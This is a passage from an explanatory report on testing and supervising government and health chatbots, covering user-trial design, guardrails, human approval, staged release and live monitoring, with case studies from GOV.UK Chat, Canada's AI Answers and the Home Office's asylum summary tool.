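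The acceptance rates may be worse for consequential answers. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot, 6 of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the linked source. A wrong tax threshold is a factual error of this kind. In the main experiment, participants who merely suspected a problem still accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

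A chatbot's manner also affects whether people act correctly on its answers, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. When the chatbot wrote like a friendly colleague, they followed 90% of the incorrect answers. When it wrote like the health department, they followed 9.1% of the incorrect answers and 90.5% of the correct ones. This may seem surprising, because the GOV.UK name increased blind trust among some users in the first GOV.UK trial.

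Showing people evidence instead of a verdict may help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people checking factual claims with different kinds of assistance. When the model's judgment was right, seeing only the evidence it had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the judgment was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm. But their task was to check facts, and someone who just wants to know when a tax return is due may not read the evidence at all.

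### Designing a user trial

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the Oxford trial's senior author, compares such testing to clinical trials for new medicines. But trials that take as long as those for medicines are too slow for chatbots. The Oxford trial was published sixteen months after data collection ended, long enough for suppliers to replace their models several times. An organisation deploying a chatbot can work faster because it needs to make a decision, not publish a journal article, and it can repeat a smaller trial after a major update.

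The trial should randomly assign people to use either the chatbot or whatever they would otherwise use. Their usual alternative may be hard to beat. In *CIVI* (2026), five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on 150 questions about civic matters, while the best model scored 77.3%. Ordinary users in a hurry would probably do worse than those five, so the control group needs a realistic time limit. The team should also give the complete tasks directly to the chatbot. If people using the chatbot fail at tasks it completes alone, the conversation needs fixing, but if the chatbot also fails alone, its answers need fixing.

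The task should require participants to find the relevant facts themselves, because that is the hardest part of the work. For the charity treasurer's tax question, they could receive the charity's founding document, its accounts and a letter from the tax office, instead of a paragraph that states the charity's legal form.

The main outcome should be what people do, such as the form they choose, the date they enter or the service they would contact. What people say they do is weaker evidence. In Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), advice from ChatGPT-5.5 did not change how much of a possible £97 prize participants chose to give to charity, even though they preferred it to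 a person's advice. In health research, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what they said they intended to do. Markers should count severe wrong actions separately, and distinguish seeking help too late from seeking it needlessly.

A chatbot with 90% accuracy would give only about 60 wrong answers to 600 people, too few to learn much about who acts on them. A separate group can therefore use a closed copy of the chatbot with some wrong answers inserted, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. This measures the share of wrong answers that people act on without checking, a missing term in the formula for expected harm. Participants need a full explanation afterwards so that nobody is left with a false belief about their taxes. The share of wrong answers should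 also stay fairly low, because people may become unusually suspicious if half the answers are wrong, as they were in *The Decision to Verify*. That proportion suits a study of trust better than a forecast of real use.

Online panels are convenient but attract practised readers. Zheng and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English and who had completed at least 200 earlier studies. A test of a benefits chatbot needs participants who struggle with forms, speak limited English or rarely go online. The team may have to recruit them through libraries and advice centres, and needs to report their results separately.

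**The sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people is:

**people per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of people in the two groups who act correctly. If 67% succeed with existing help, detecting a rise to 77% takes about 310 people per group, and a rise to 72% takes about 1,330. Severe errors are rarer, so detecting an increase in them takes more people, about 2,320 per group for an increase from 1% to 2%. A team that cannot recruit that many can set more dangerous tasks, where severe errors are more common. Detecting an increase from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people per group.

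The team should decide before the trial which results would block the release. This rule should apply to the whole confidence interval, because otherwise a trial too small to detect harm will look like proof of safety. The table gives an invented result for a trial with 600 people per group, each doing one task.

| | Chatbot | Existing help | Difference (95% interval) | Limit set in advance | Result |
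|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 420 (70%) | 402 (67%) | +3 points (−2.3 to +8.3) | At most 5 points worse | Pass |
| Severe wrong action | 12 (2%) | 6 (1%) | +1 point (−0.4 to +2.4) | At most 1 point more | Block |

The chatbot passes on right actions because the lower end of the interval is above the limit, but it fails on severe errors because the trial cannot rule out 2.4 extra severe errors per 100 people. The difference of six people may be due to chance, but before releasing the chatbot the organisation would have to run a larger trial, or remove the dangerous topics and test again. The same rule should apply to each group of vulnerable users, with enough people in each group to make the interval usefully narrow.

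## Safeguards around each answer

An organisation that decides its chatbot shouldn't cover a dangerous topic still needs safeguards around the model to stop it from answering questions about that topic. Some safeguards act on the question, some act on the answer, and others depend on what the user or a member of staff does next. A *guardrail* is a check that blocks or changes a question before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it.

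### Limits on scope

A chatbot can stay within a limited scope only if the system can detect questions that fall outside it. GOV.UK Chat detects them with question routing, in which a language model labels each message and picks one of a fixed set of response strategies. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, this stops the chatbot from answering harmful and irrelevant requests and lets it suggest another way forward when it can't help. But the router can mislabel a message, which may be why a Which? writer who asked about reducing inheritance tax got a refusal instead of the general rules.

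Strict limits can exclude a large share of users. Alan, a French health insurer, added a chatbot called Mo to a medical chat service that its doctors already ran. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that over three weeks the software classified 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) as out of scope because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or showed signs of mental distress. Alan could set such a strict limit because its staff could take those conversations. A public body that set the same limit without staff to take over would leave those people without an answer.

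Screening people beforehand can miss subjects that come up later. AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two of the 114 people who started a conversation turned out to fall under these exclusions. They wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. A chatbot therefore needs to check at every message whether the subject is still within its scope, since a question about a late tax return may turn into one about bankruptcy.

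### Clarifying questions

Asking for missing facts made the Fitbit chatbot more accurate, but it also made Zheng and colleagues' participants read less carefully. Before AMIE gives an assessment, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. This may help, though the AMIE researchers did not measure its effect separately. A tax chatbot could likewise tell the charity treasurer which kind of charity it has assumed. The treasurer could then correct a wrong assumption, but a summary cannot reveal a fact that nobody has mentioned.

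Each extra exchange also takes time. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and satisfaction rose when the Government Digital Service simulated faster replies.

### Checks before the model answers

GOV.UK Chat's first guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. Its developers designed it with content designers, legal advisers and *red teams*, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to provoke improper answers, and the guardrails blocked them all. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of such attempts could still succeed, provided that future attempts resemble past ones. They may not, because people change their methods when the old ones fail. The count also leaves out any attempts that nobody recognised.

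The pilots had about one such attempt for every 52 questions. Faulty answers to ordinary questions were probably more common, and this guardrail doesn't prevent them because the questions themselves are fine.

The main drawback of a guardrail is that it may block legitimate questions. A filter for violent language, for example, could block a question about how to get a court order against a violent partner. A team should include sensitive but legitimate questions like this in its test set and report how many the guardrail blocks.

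### Approved sources and partial answers

Restricting a chatbot to approved sources reduces the risk that it will answer from its training data instead. GOV.UK Chat's developers instruct the model to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it used. When the chatbot can give only a partial answer, it directs the user to the most relevant guidance. The developers say that changing the model's instructions and data format significantly improved accuracy and completeness and helped it avoid invented links, but they don't give a figure. A team can measure a safeguard's effect by running its test set with the safeguard on and then off.

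Chatbots do not always follow their instructions, as AVA showed when it mentioned a law school that does not exist, and an answer that matches an approved page can still mislead. Restricting a chatbot to approved pages also leaves some people without an answer, because many situations are more specific than the published guidance.

### Checks after the model answers

GOV.UK Chat's second guardrail checks the finished answer before the user sees it. A check at this point can catch offensive wording or a statement that the retrieved passages don't support. Omissions are harder to catch. If a rule has an exception and the search failed to find the page that describes it, a checker given only the retrieved passages can't detect that the exception is missing.

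Models also have trouble applying an organisation's own rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,000 conversations, along with written policies of about 20 rules each, and tested whether they could identify every rule that the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions. When the policies also used unfamiliar, invented concepts, the figure fell to 12.9%. The 35.3% result is the most relevant to tax and benefits, where exceptions are common. But most services don't need a perfect list, because a guardrail can block a bad answer after finding one of the rules it breaks.

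Because language models' errors tend to overlap, a second checker may add little. Two checkers that each miss 30% of wrong answers would together miss 9% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 30% if they missed the same ones.

Checking a whole answer before the user sees it also causes a delay. The Government Digital Service is considering *streaming*, which shows an answer as the model writes it. Users liked this in tests, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails, because a user could otherwise read an error, and perhaps act on it, before the check was complete.

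### Links to sources

After these automatic checks, the next safeguard is a source link that the user can check. A link helps only if it leads to the right page and the user opens it, and its presence is little evidence that the answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant relation between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, 97.8%, but came fifth in accuracy with 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, at 84.7%, and was 93.7% accurate. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relation, but these results show that users shouldn't treat a link as proof that an answer is right.

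Few people open the links. The Pew Research Center studied the Google searches of 900 people and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and people may check more when money is at stake. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found low click rates even among 12 students asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, while satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5. The study was small and used general-knowledge questions. Still, if 12% of users opened a link and all of them spotted an error in the answer, 88% of users would miss it.

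The Government Digital Service reports that pilot users appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but not how many did so.

Whether someone checks an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check answers, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people how chatbots work may therefore improve their judgment without making them check more often.

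A better approach is to make checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence that opened within the page than with links to other sites. A chatbot could therefore print the decisive sentence from the official page beside its answer. For the question about the heating payment, that would be the sentence with the £35,000 income threshold. This takes up space on a small screen, and it fails if the software picks the wrong sentence.

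### Warnings

GOV.UK Chat's introductory screens describe the chatbot's purpose and how the service uses people's data, and include advice to double-check its answers. A general warning is a weak safeguard, whatever its value as a legal defence, because it is the same for right and wrong answers and few users check every answer.

A chatbot could instead show how confident it is in each answer. Warren and colleagues tested several such signals, as well as labels describing the sources. The signals had small effects on how people saw the answer, which disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answer whichever signal came with it.

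Confidence signals are also easy to misread. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One woman said she would take high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". For a user like her, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer is worse than no label because it discourages her from checking.

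Warnings about specific passages can also have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A team testing a warning therefore needs to measure its effect on both kinds of error.

### Transfer to a person

Some users need a person, either because the chatbot can't answer or because the answer depends on their records. During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. The chatbot can't yet connect them to one, but the Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to departments' support staff on the same screen.

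Mo has more extensive safeguards. It starts by restating the patient's concern and asking whether the patient wants to begin with Mo or wait for a doctor. Of those who replied, 81% chose Mo. A doctor can take over at any point, after which Mo never rejoins the conversation. A doctor must also contact the patient after Mo has finished. This follow-up matters because, if doctors step in only on request, a confident wrong answer can go unchecked when neither the software nor the user has any reason to call for help.

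The workload from transferring questions to staff depends on volume. If the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, which took about 9,800 questions a day, passed on 12% of them, staff would receive almost 1,200 extra enquiries daily. An organisation without enough staff for this has to transfer only urgent or high-risk cases, because sending everyone to a phone line with a two-hour queue would protect very few of them.

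### Four ways to supervise a chatbot

The most demanding safeguard is to have a person check every answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that medical chatbots have no agreed form of oversight, and existing services differ in when the person steps in.

SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) describes how advisers at the charity Citizens Advice use Caddy. An adviser types in a question, and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as GOV.UK. The adviser receives the answer only after a supervisor has reviewed and approved it, and then talks to the client. The client therefore has to wait for both the adviser and the supervisor.

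Mo's messages go to the patient at once. A doctor must rate each one within 15 minutes and can hide it. In the trial, doctors rated 45 of 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They found inaccuracies in about 5% of the 298 completed conversations, including one where the inaccuracies were potentially dangerous. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. But patients typically replied about a minute after a message, so they could have acted on a bad one before a doctor had to review it. The doctors who supervised Mo also supplied the ratings, so the results leave out any errors they overlooked.

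In the AMIE study, a doctor watched each conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

Therabot, a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College in the US, had the lightest supervision of the four. Staff monitored all of its replies and contacted participants when something went wrong. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental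 Health Benefits* (2025) reports 106 participants. Nearly all of them used Therabot and sent 260 messages on average, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages.

| | When a person checks | What that person can do | Interventions in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy | Before the adviser sees the answer | Withhold approval | No trial described here |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each message | Hide the message or take over | 3 of 1,265 messages hidden |
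| AMIE | During the conversation | Stop it, or correct errors afterwards | 0 of 100 conversations stopped |
| Therabot | After the reply | Contact the participant | 15 for safety, 13 to correct replies |

These rates don't show which chatbot is safest, because hiding a message, stopping a conversation and contacting a participant are different decisions, and the users had different problems.

The choice among the four should depend on how quickly a wrong answer could do harm. A 15-minute delay is acceptable for a question about next month's tax deadline but not for one about chest pain. A stricter design keeps the chatbot's advice from the patient. In an earlier simulation, AMIE only collected the patient's history, and its suggested diagnosis and plan went to a supervising doctor. Patients can't act on unreviewed advice under this design, but they also don't get an immediate answer.

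### What zero stops in 100 conversations can show

No supervisor had to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* presents this as evidence that such a chatbot is feasible and safe in conversation under supervision. The result makes frequent serious failures unlikely among similar patients, but a chatbot that needed stopping in 1% of conversations would still have about a 37% chance of completing 100 without a stop. By the rule of three, the true rate of needed stops could be as high as about 3%.

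Even that limit applies only if AMIE is treated as a single system. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. The result for the final version therefore comes from only about 50 conversations, which puts its limit at about 6%.

Errors can also occur without a conversation being stopped. Supervisors made remarks to patients in three of the 100 conversations. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of such remarks between 1% and 8.5%.

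The patients were also easier to serve than the general public. All spoke English as their main language, had a laptop or desktop computer and had booked an appointment for a single complaint. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study could not test how well AMIE handles them. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

Above all, the study cannot show that AMIE would be safe without supervision, because the doctor was there to correct errors before the patient left the call. It also did not test a less demanding form of oversight, as each conversation took up a doctor's time. About 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of problems with their devices. The study also shows that a planned review can easily be missed. The patient's own clinician was supposed to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the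 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to.

### Whether human approvers catch errors

Approval protects users only if the approver notices the mistake. Biro and colleagues tested this by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

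This was a simulation, and doctors may be more careful when a real patient will read the reply. Expertise and real stakes do seem to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of experts doing tasks from their own work showed little or no such bias, while most of the strong effects came from paid online participants with no stake in the task. But Biro and colleagues' doctors were experts doing a familiar task, and they still missed most of the errors.

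None of these studies measured whether approvers miss more errors as volume rises, but the workload makes it likely. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that fixing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing their own replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent and that nearly all drafts needed edits. An approver under pressure can save time by reading less carefully, and nobody will notice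 until an error gets through.

At the Canada Revenue Agency's volume, checking every answer for one minute would take about 163 hours a day, or more than 20 people working full time. If the chatbot was 90% accurate and the checkers missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors did, about 650 faulty answers a day would still reach the public. Tax officers might do better or worse than doctors, but full approval doesn't suit a service of this size. Full approval makes more sense for a small number of dangerous topics, where each approver sees few enough answers to compare them properly with the official page.

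An organisation that relies on approval should measure how well approval works. It can occasionally add a draft answer to one of its own questions with a known error to the queue, block that draft from reaching users, and record how often approvers catch the error. If the detection rate drops on busy days, approvers have too many answers to check.

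## Widening access in stages and checking live conversations

If a chatbot gives too many answers for staff to approve each one, most wrong answers will reach users. An organisation can still limit how many people a hidden fault affects by using a *staged release*, in which it gives a small group access first and admits more people only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. It also checks real conversations continuously during and after the stages, which is called *live monitoring*.

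### Conditions for expanding and pausing

The Government of Canada's *Iterative design for AI help applications* advises departments to give early versions to call-centre staff, who can rate the answers. Staff know what callers ask, but they don't type questions the way callers would, so the next group has to come from the public. A team can keep that group small by inviting only some visitors or by offering the chatbot on only a few web pages.

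How much a team learns from a stage depends on how many answers experts mark. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions, a stage with 2,000 questions has about an 86% chance of producing at least one. But if experts mark a random 300 of those answers, they have only about a 26% chance of seeing one. Marking all 2,000 at five minutes each would take about 167 hours. A team may be able to do that for one stage, but it won't be able to mark every answer after a full launch.

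The team might expand access only after experts have marked at least 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found no dangerous errors, and the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy is above 90%. In a sample of 1,000, at least 919 answers would have to be correct to meet that accuracy threshold. The team should also have fixed and retested every serious fault from the previous stage.

Pausing should require less evidence than expanding, because users bear the risk while the team waits for certainty. One confirmed dangerous answer is enough to close that topic until the team knows the cause. A drop in measured accuracy is harder to act on because it may be a false alarm. If a team tests for a drop every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) cites a monitoring method that combines automated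 marks with a few reliable ones to limit false alarms, even when a team checks continually. A simpler option is to mark a second sample before pausing, unless the errors are dangerous.

### Canada's AI Answers trials

AI Answers is a Canadian government chatbot that answers questions about all federal services, using only government web pages. It is separate from the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which develops it, widened access mainly by inviting visitors on more pages to use it. The Government of Canada has published results from three trials.

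| | Trial 1, June–July 2025 | Trial 2, October–November 2025 | Trial 3, December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers marked | 800 or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Reported accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The team reports that experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions, but its figures don't quite agree. It gives the number of marked answers in the first trial as 800 in one place and as 13% of the trial's total, or about 230, in another. The overall 30% is correct only if the smaller number is used and the count includes 174 answers that software marked in the third trial. The difference affects how precise the first trial's result is. With 800 randomly chosen answers, 94% accuracy would have an uncertainty range of about 92% to 95%, and with 230 it would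 be about 90% to 96%.

How reviewers chose the answers matters more. In the third trial, staff from four partner departments marked at least 25% of the questions about their own content. The team doesn't say that the staff chose those questions at random. If reviewers in the second trial had tended to skip complicated questions, and the chatbot got only 85% of the unmarked answers right, its accuracy across the whole trial would have been 88.5% instead of 95%. Reviewers might equally have picked answers that looked suspicious, and then the true accuracy would be higher than reported.

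The marking rule was also fairly lenient. In the second trial, reviewers found errors in 5% of answers but rated only 80.5% as "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. Roughly one answer in seven therefore had no recorded error but was still not rated golden. In the third trial, reviewers' most common criticism was that a link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed, a much smaller fault than a missing condition. The golden share rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second, so the chatbot seems to have improved more than the one-point rise in accuracy suggests.

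The 1.7-point rise between the second and third trials is about the most that chance alone would usually produce in random samples of that size. The questions had also changed. In the second trial, 462 questions were about AI Answers itself, and the third added visitors to pages on employment insurance, public service pensions, Indian status, flu and measles. Only 0.03% to 0.04% of visitors to the health pages tried the chatbot, compared with up to 2% on the Contact page, so the overall accuracy figure may include very few health questions.

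Gil Côté, the product manager, has compared the chatbot with ChatGPT, which people might otherwise use. In CSPS's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a video from the government's staff college, he said ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of common Canada.ca questions. He did not say which version of ChatGPT he meant or how AI Answers scored on the same set.

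### What the team changed between trials

The team used the gaps between trials to act on what it found. Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reports that 12% of questions in June were only one or two words long. In July the team blocked very short questions, told users how to ask better ones and offered them a search page. It also cut the maximum length from 400 to 260 characters, because long questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. Both changes probably raised accuracy partly by turning away difficult questions. The reported 94% combines results from before and after these changes.

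The shorter limit may also exclude people with complicated problems. The team gives the example of a question from someone who receives tax refunds by direct deposit but keeps getting Old Age Security payments by cheque. That question is about 225 characters long and concerns only two programmes.

Some users in the second trial didn't answer the chatbot's clarifying questions, apparently because they hadn't scrolled down far enough to see them. The team added a signal that there was more to read. In the third trial, follow-up questions were 2% more likely to produce errors than first questions, and the team began looking for the cause. The partner departments also found faults in their own websites. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, found outdated instructions for submitting forms. Correcting a page like that also helps people who never use the chatbot.

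By July 2026 the team had run a fourth trial, bringing the total to more than 8,000 questions, according to *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), FWD50's summary of a talk by one of the system's architects. The Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* lists the expected launch as the 2026–27 financial year.

The Government of Canada's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) lists defined accuracy thresholds among the requirements for a full public service. The team doesn't publish the thresholds or the results that would have made it pause. Outsiders can see that access widened after good results, but they can't tell whether bad results would have stopped the expansion.

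### From a logged conversation to a repair

Live monitoring begins with a log that lets the team reconstruct how the chatbot produced an answer. It should record the question, the passages the search found, the answer, its links and the time, along with the versions of the model, its instructions and the copied web pages. Without the passages, the team can't tell whether the search or the model caused an error.

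Privacy and safety filters can leave gaps in the log. An early prototype of AI Answers discarded messages containing obscenities or threatening words. The Government of Canada's *AI Answers* acknowledges that the developers would therefore have no record of how often people sent such messages. They considered storing the messages with the offending words removed so that they could at least count them.

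Next, software draws a random sample from all conversations, including those in which the chatbot declined to answer. A sample of 100 answers a week gives only a rough weekly figure. After 13 weeks the team has 1,300 marked answers. If accuracy is 90% and the chatbot hasn't changed over that period, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points.

As in tests before release, the team adds targeted samples of rare, high-risk topics and weights the results by real use. It should also target recently revised pages, less common languages and follow-up questions.

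Automated flags then point reviewers to individual answers that look wrong. Software can flag an answer with an amount or date that isn't in the retrieved passages, or a user who asks the same thing three times in different words. An automated grader can flag other answers. To measure how many faults the flags miss, the team needs plenty of known faults. In Jarmak's example, 2% of live items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

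Experts should mark live answers by the same rule they used before release. It also helps to mix the random, targeted and flagged answers and hide which is which, because an expert who knows that software flagged an answer will probably look harder for a fault.

Someone has to find the step that caused each faulty answer, because the repair depends on the cause. If the cause is an outdated page, rewriting the model's instructions will not correct the page, and it may hide the problem by fixing only the answer to the question that revealed it.

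After a repair, the team retests the original question, several rewordings of it, and a wider set of questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly. It also needs some new questions, because a chatbot that already has the approved answer to a test question will do well on it. Ryan Hyma, a technical adviser on AI Answers, said in the CSPS video that the system draws on earlier answers that experts have approved. This is a sensible way to reuse their work, but it means that questions with approved answers can't show how well the system handles new ones.

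### Why flagged conversations cannot give the error rate

Reviewers find many errors in flagged conversations because the flags are meant to mark conversations likely to contain them. The table shows a hypothetical week in which a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them faulty.

| | Answers | Faulty answers | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Flagged, with the original settings | 400 | 200 | 50% |
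| Flagged, with more sensitive settings | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

A team that looked only at flagged answers would put the error rate at 50%, ten times too high. If it then made the flags more sensitive, the rate would appear to halve even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Dividing the 200 confirmed errors by all 10,000 answers gives 2%, which is too low because it counts every unflagged answer as correct.

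The missing information is the error rate among the 9,600 unflagged answers. If experts check a random 300 of those and find nine errors, they can estimate that about 288 unflagged answers are faulty. Adding the 200 known errors gives 488, or 4.9% of all answers, which is close to the true rate. The uncertainty is still large, since nine errors in 300 are compatible with an overall rate between about 3.5% and 7.4%.

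### What ratings and complaints miss

The share of positive user ratings for AI Answers fell from 88% to 65% while its measured accuracy rose. The team attributes the drop to later questions being more complex. That may be right, but anyone relying on ratings would have concluded that the chatbot was getting worse.

A chatbot trial in Rio de Janeiro shows that users may give a correct answer a bad rating. The state government had built a chatbot to direct people to more than 2,500 services on its portal. From 17 to 21 February 2025, over 500 passers-by tried it on laptops at Central do Brasil, a large railway station, and had about 700 conversations. Many wanted services run by the city or the federal government and were frustrated when the chatbot correctly replied that it had found no such service, according to *How do you know if your AI chatbot is actually working?* by Japeto, the British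 chatbot company that worked on the evaluation. Japeto concludes that dislikes alone would have made the chatbot look less accurate than it was, but doesn't say how many such cases there were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The government's reviewers also marked each answer for quality, accuracy and relevance. The three scores were closely correlated, so Japeto suggests that one well-designed question might be enough for routine monitoring. This is plausible for a chatbot that matches people to services, where an answer is usually either right or wrong, but it would be risky for questions about tax or benefits, where accuracy and completeness need separate marks.

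A good rating for a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake. Canadian guidance suggests that users who choose "Needs improvement" should be able to say whether the answer was unclear, off topic, incomplete or incorrect. This gives reviewers a lead, but users can report an answer as incomplete only if they know what is missing. The Government of Canada (2026) also tells departments to judge a chatbot by the accuracy of its answers and by how many people report that it solved their problem, rather than by how many people use it. Both measures are necessary because someone who has read the wrong deadline may sincerely report that their problem is solved.

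Inviting randomly chosen users to a survey, as the Canadian guidance recommends, reduces the bias towards people with strong opinions.

### A staff-facing example: the Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office's asylum tools serve staff, not the public, but they have figures from both a pilot and live use, which is rare. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. In the pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026.

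Between April and July, the department's specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 22% of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or about 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random, the true failure rate would be between 17% and 28% based on the first review and between 11% and 20% based on the second, both above 9%.

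However, the two stages probably used different marking rules. The pilot figure includes summaries with missing information. In live checks, a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that specialists also score whether a summary omits important facts, but a bad score for this cannot fail it. The live rule is therefore stricter in one respect but more lenient about omissions, so the figures cannot show exactly how much worse the tool became.

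*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, criticises the Home Office for checking just 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is based on an estimated total of about 70,000 cases, because the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The small share matters little for estimating the error rate, since a random sample of 203 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 700,000. But sampling doesn't protect claimants whose summaries go unchecked, and a failure rate near 20% is a good reason to check many more.

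Complaints would have suggested far fewer bad summaries. Illingworth found that the feedback inbox where caseworkers can report them received seven reports in four months. If even 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, that would be about 10,500. Trained staff with the full interview record reported almost none of them, so an organisation can't expect members of the public to report many wrong answers.

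The Home Office argues that caseworkers do not depend on the summaries. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, described the tool in *Asylum*, a written answer, as an aid that cannot decide a claim. In October, a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the department regularly monitors the tools, and that it has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers must also read all the evidence, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. But in the pilot, caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Presumably some of them read less of the transcript or read it less closely.

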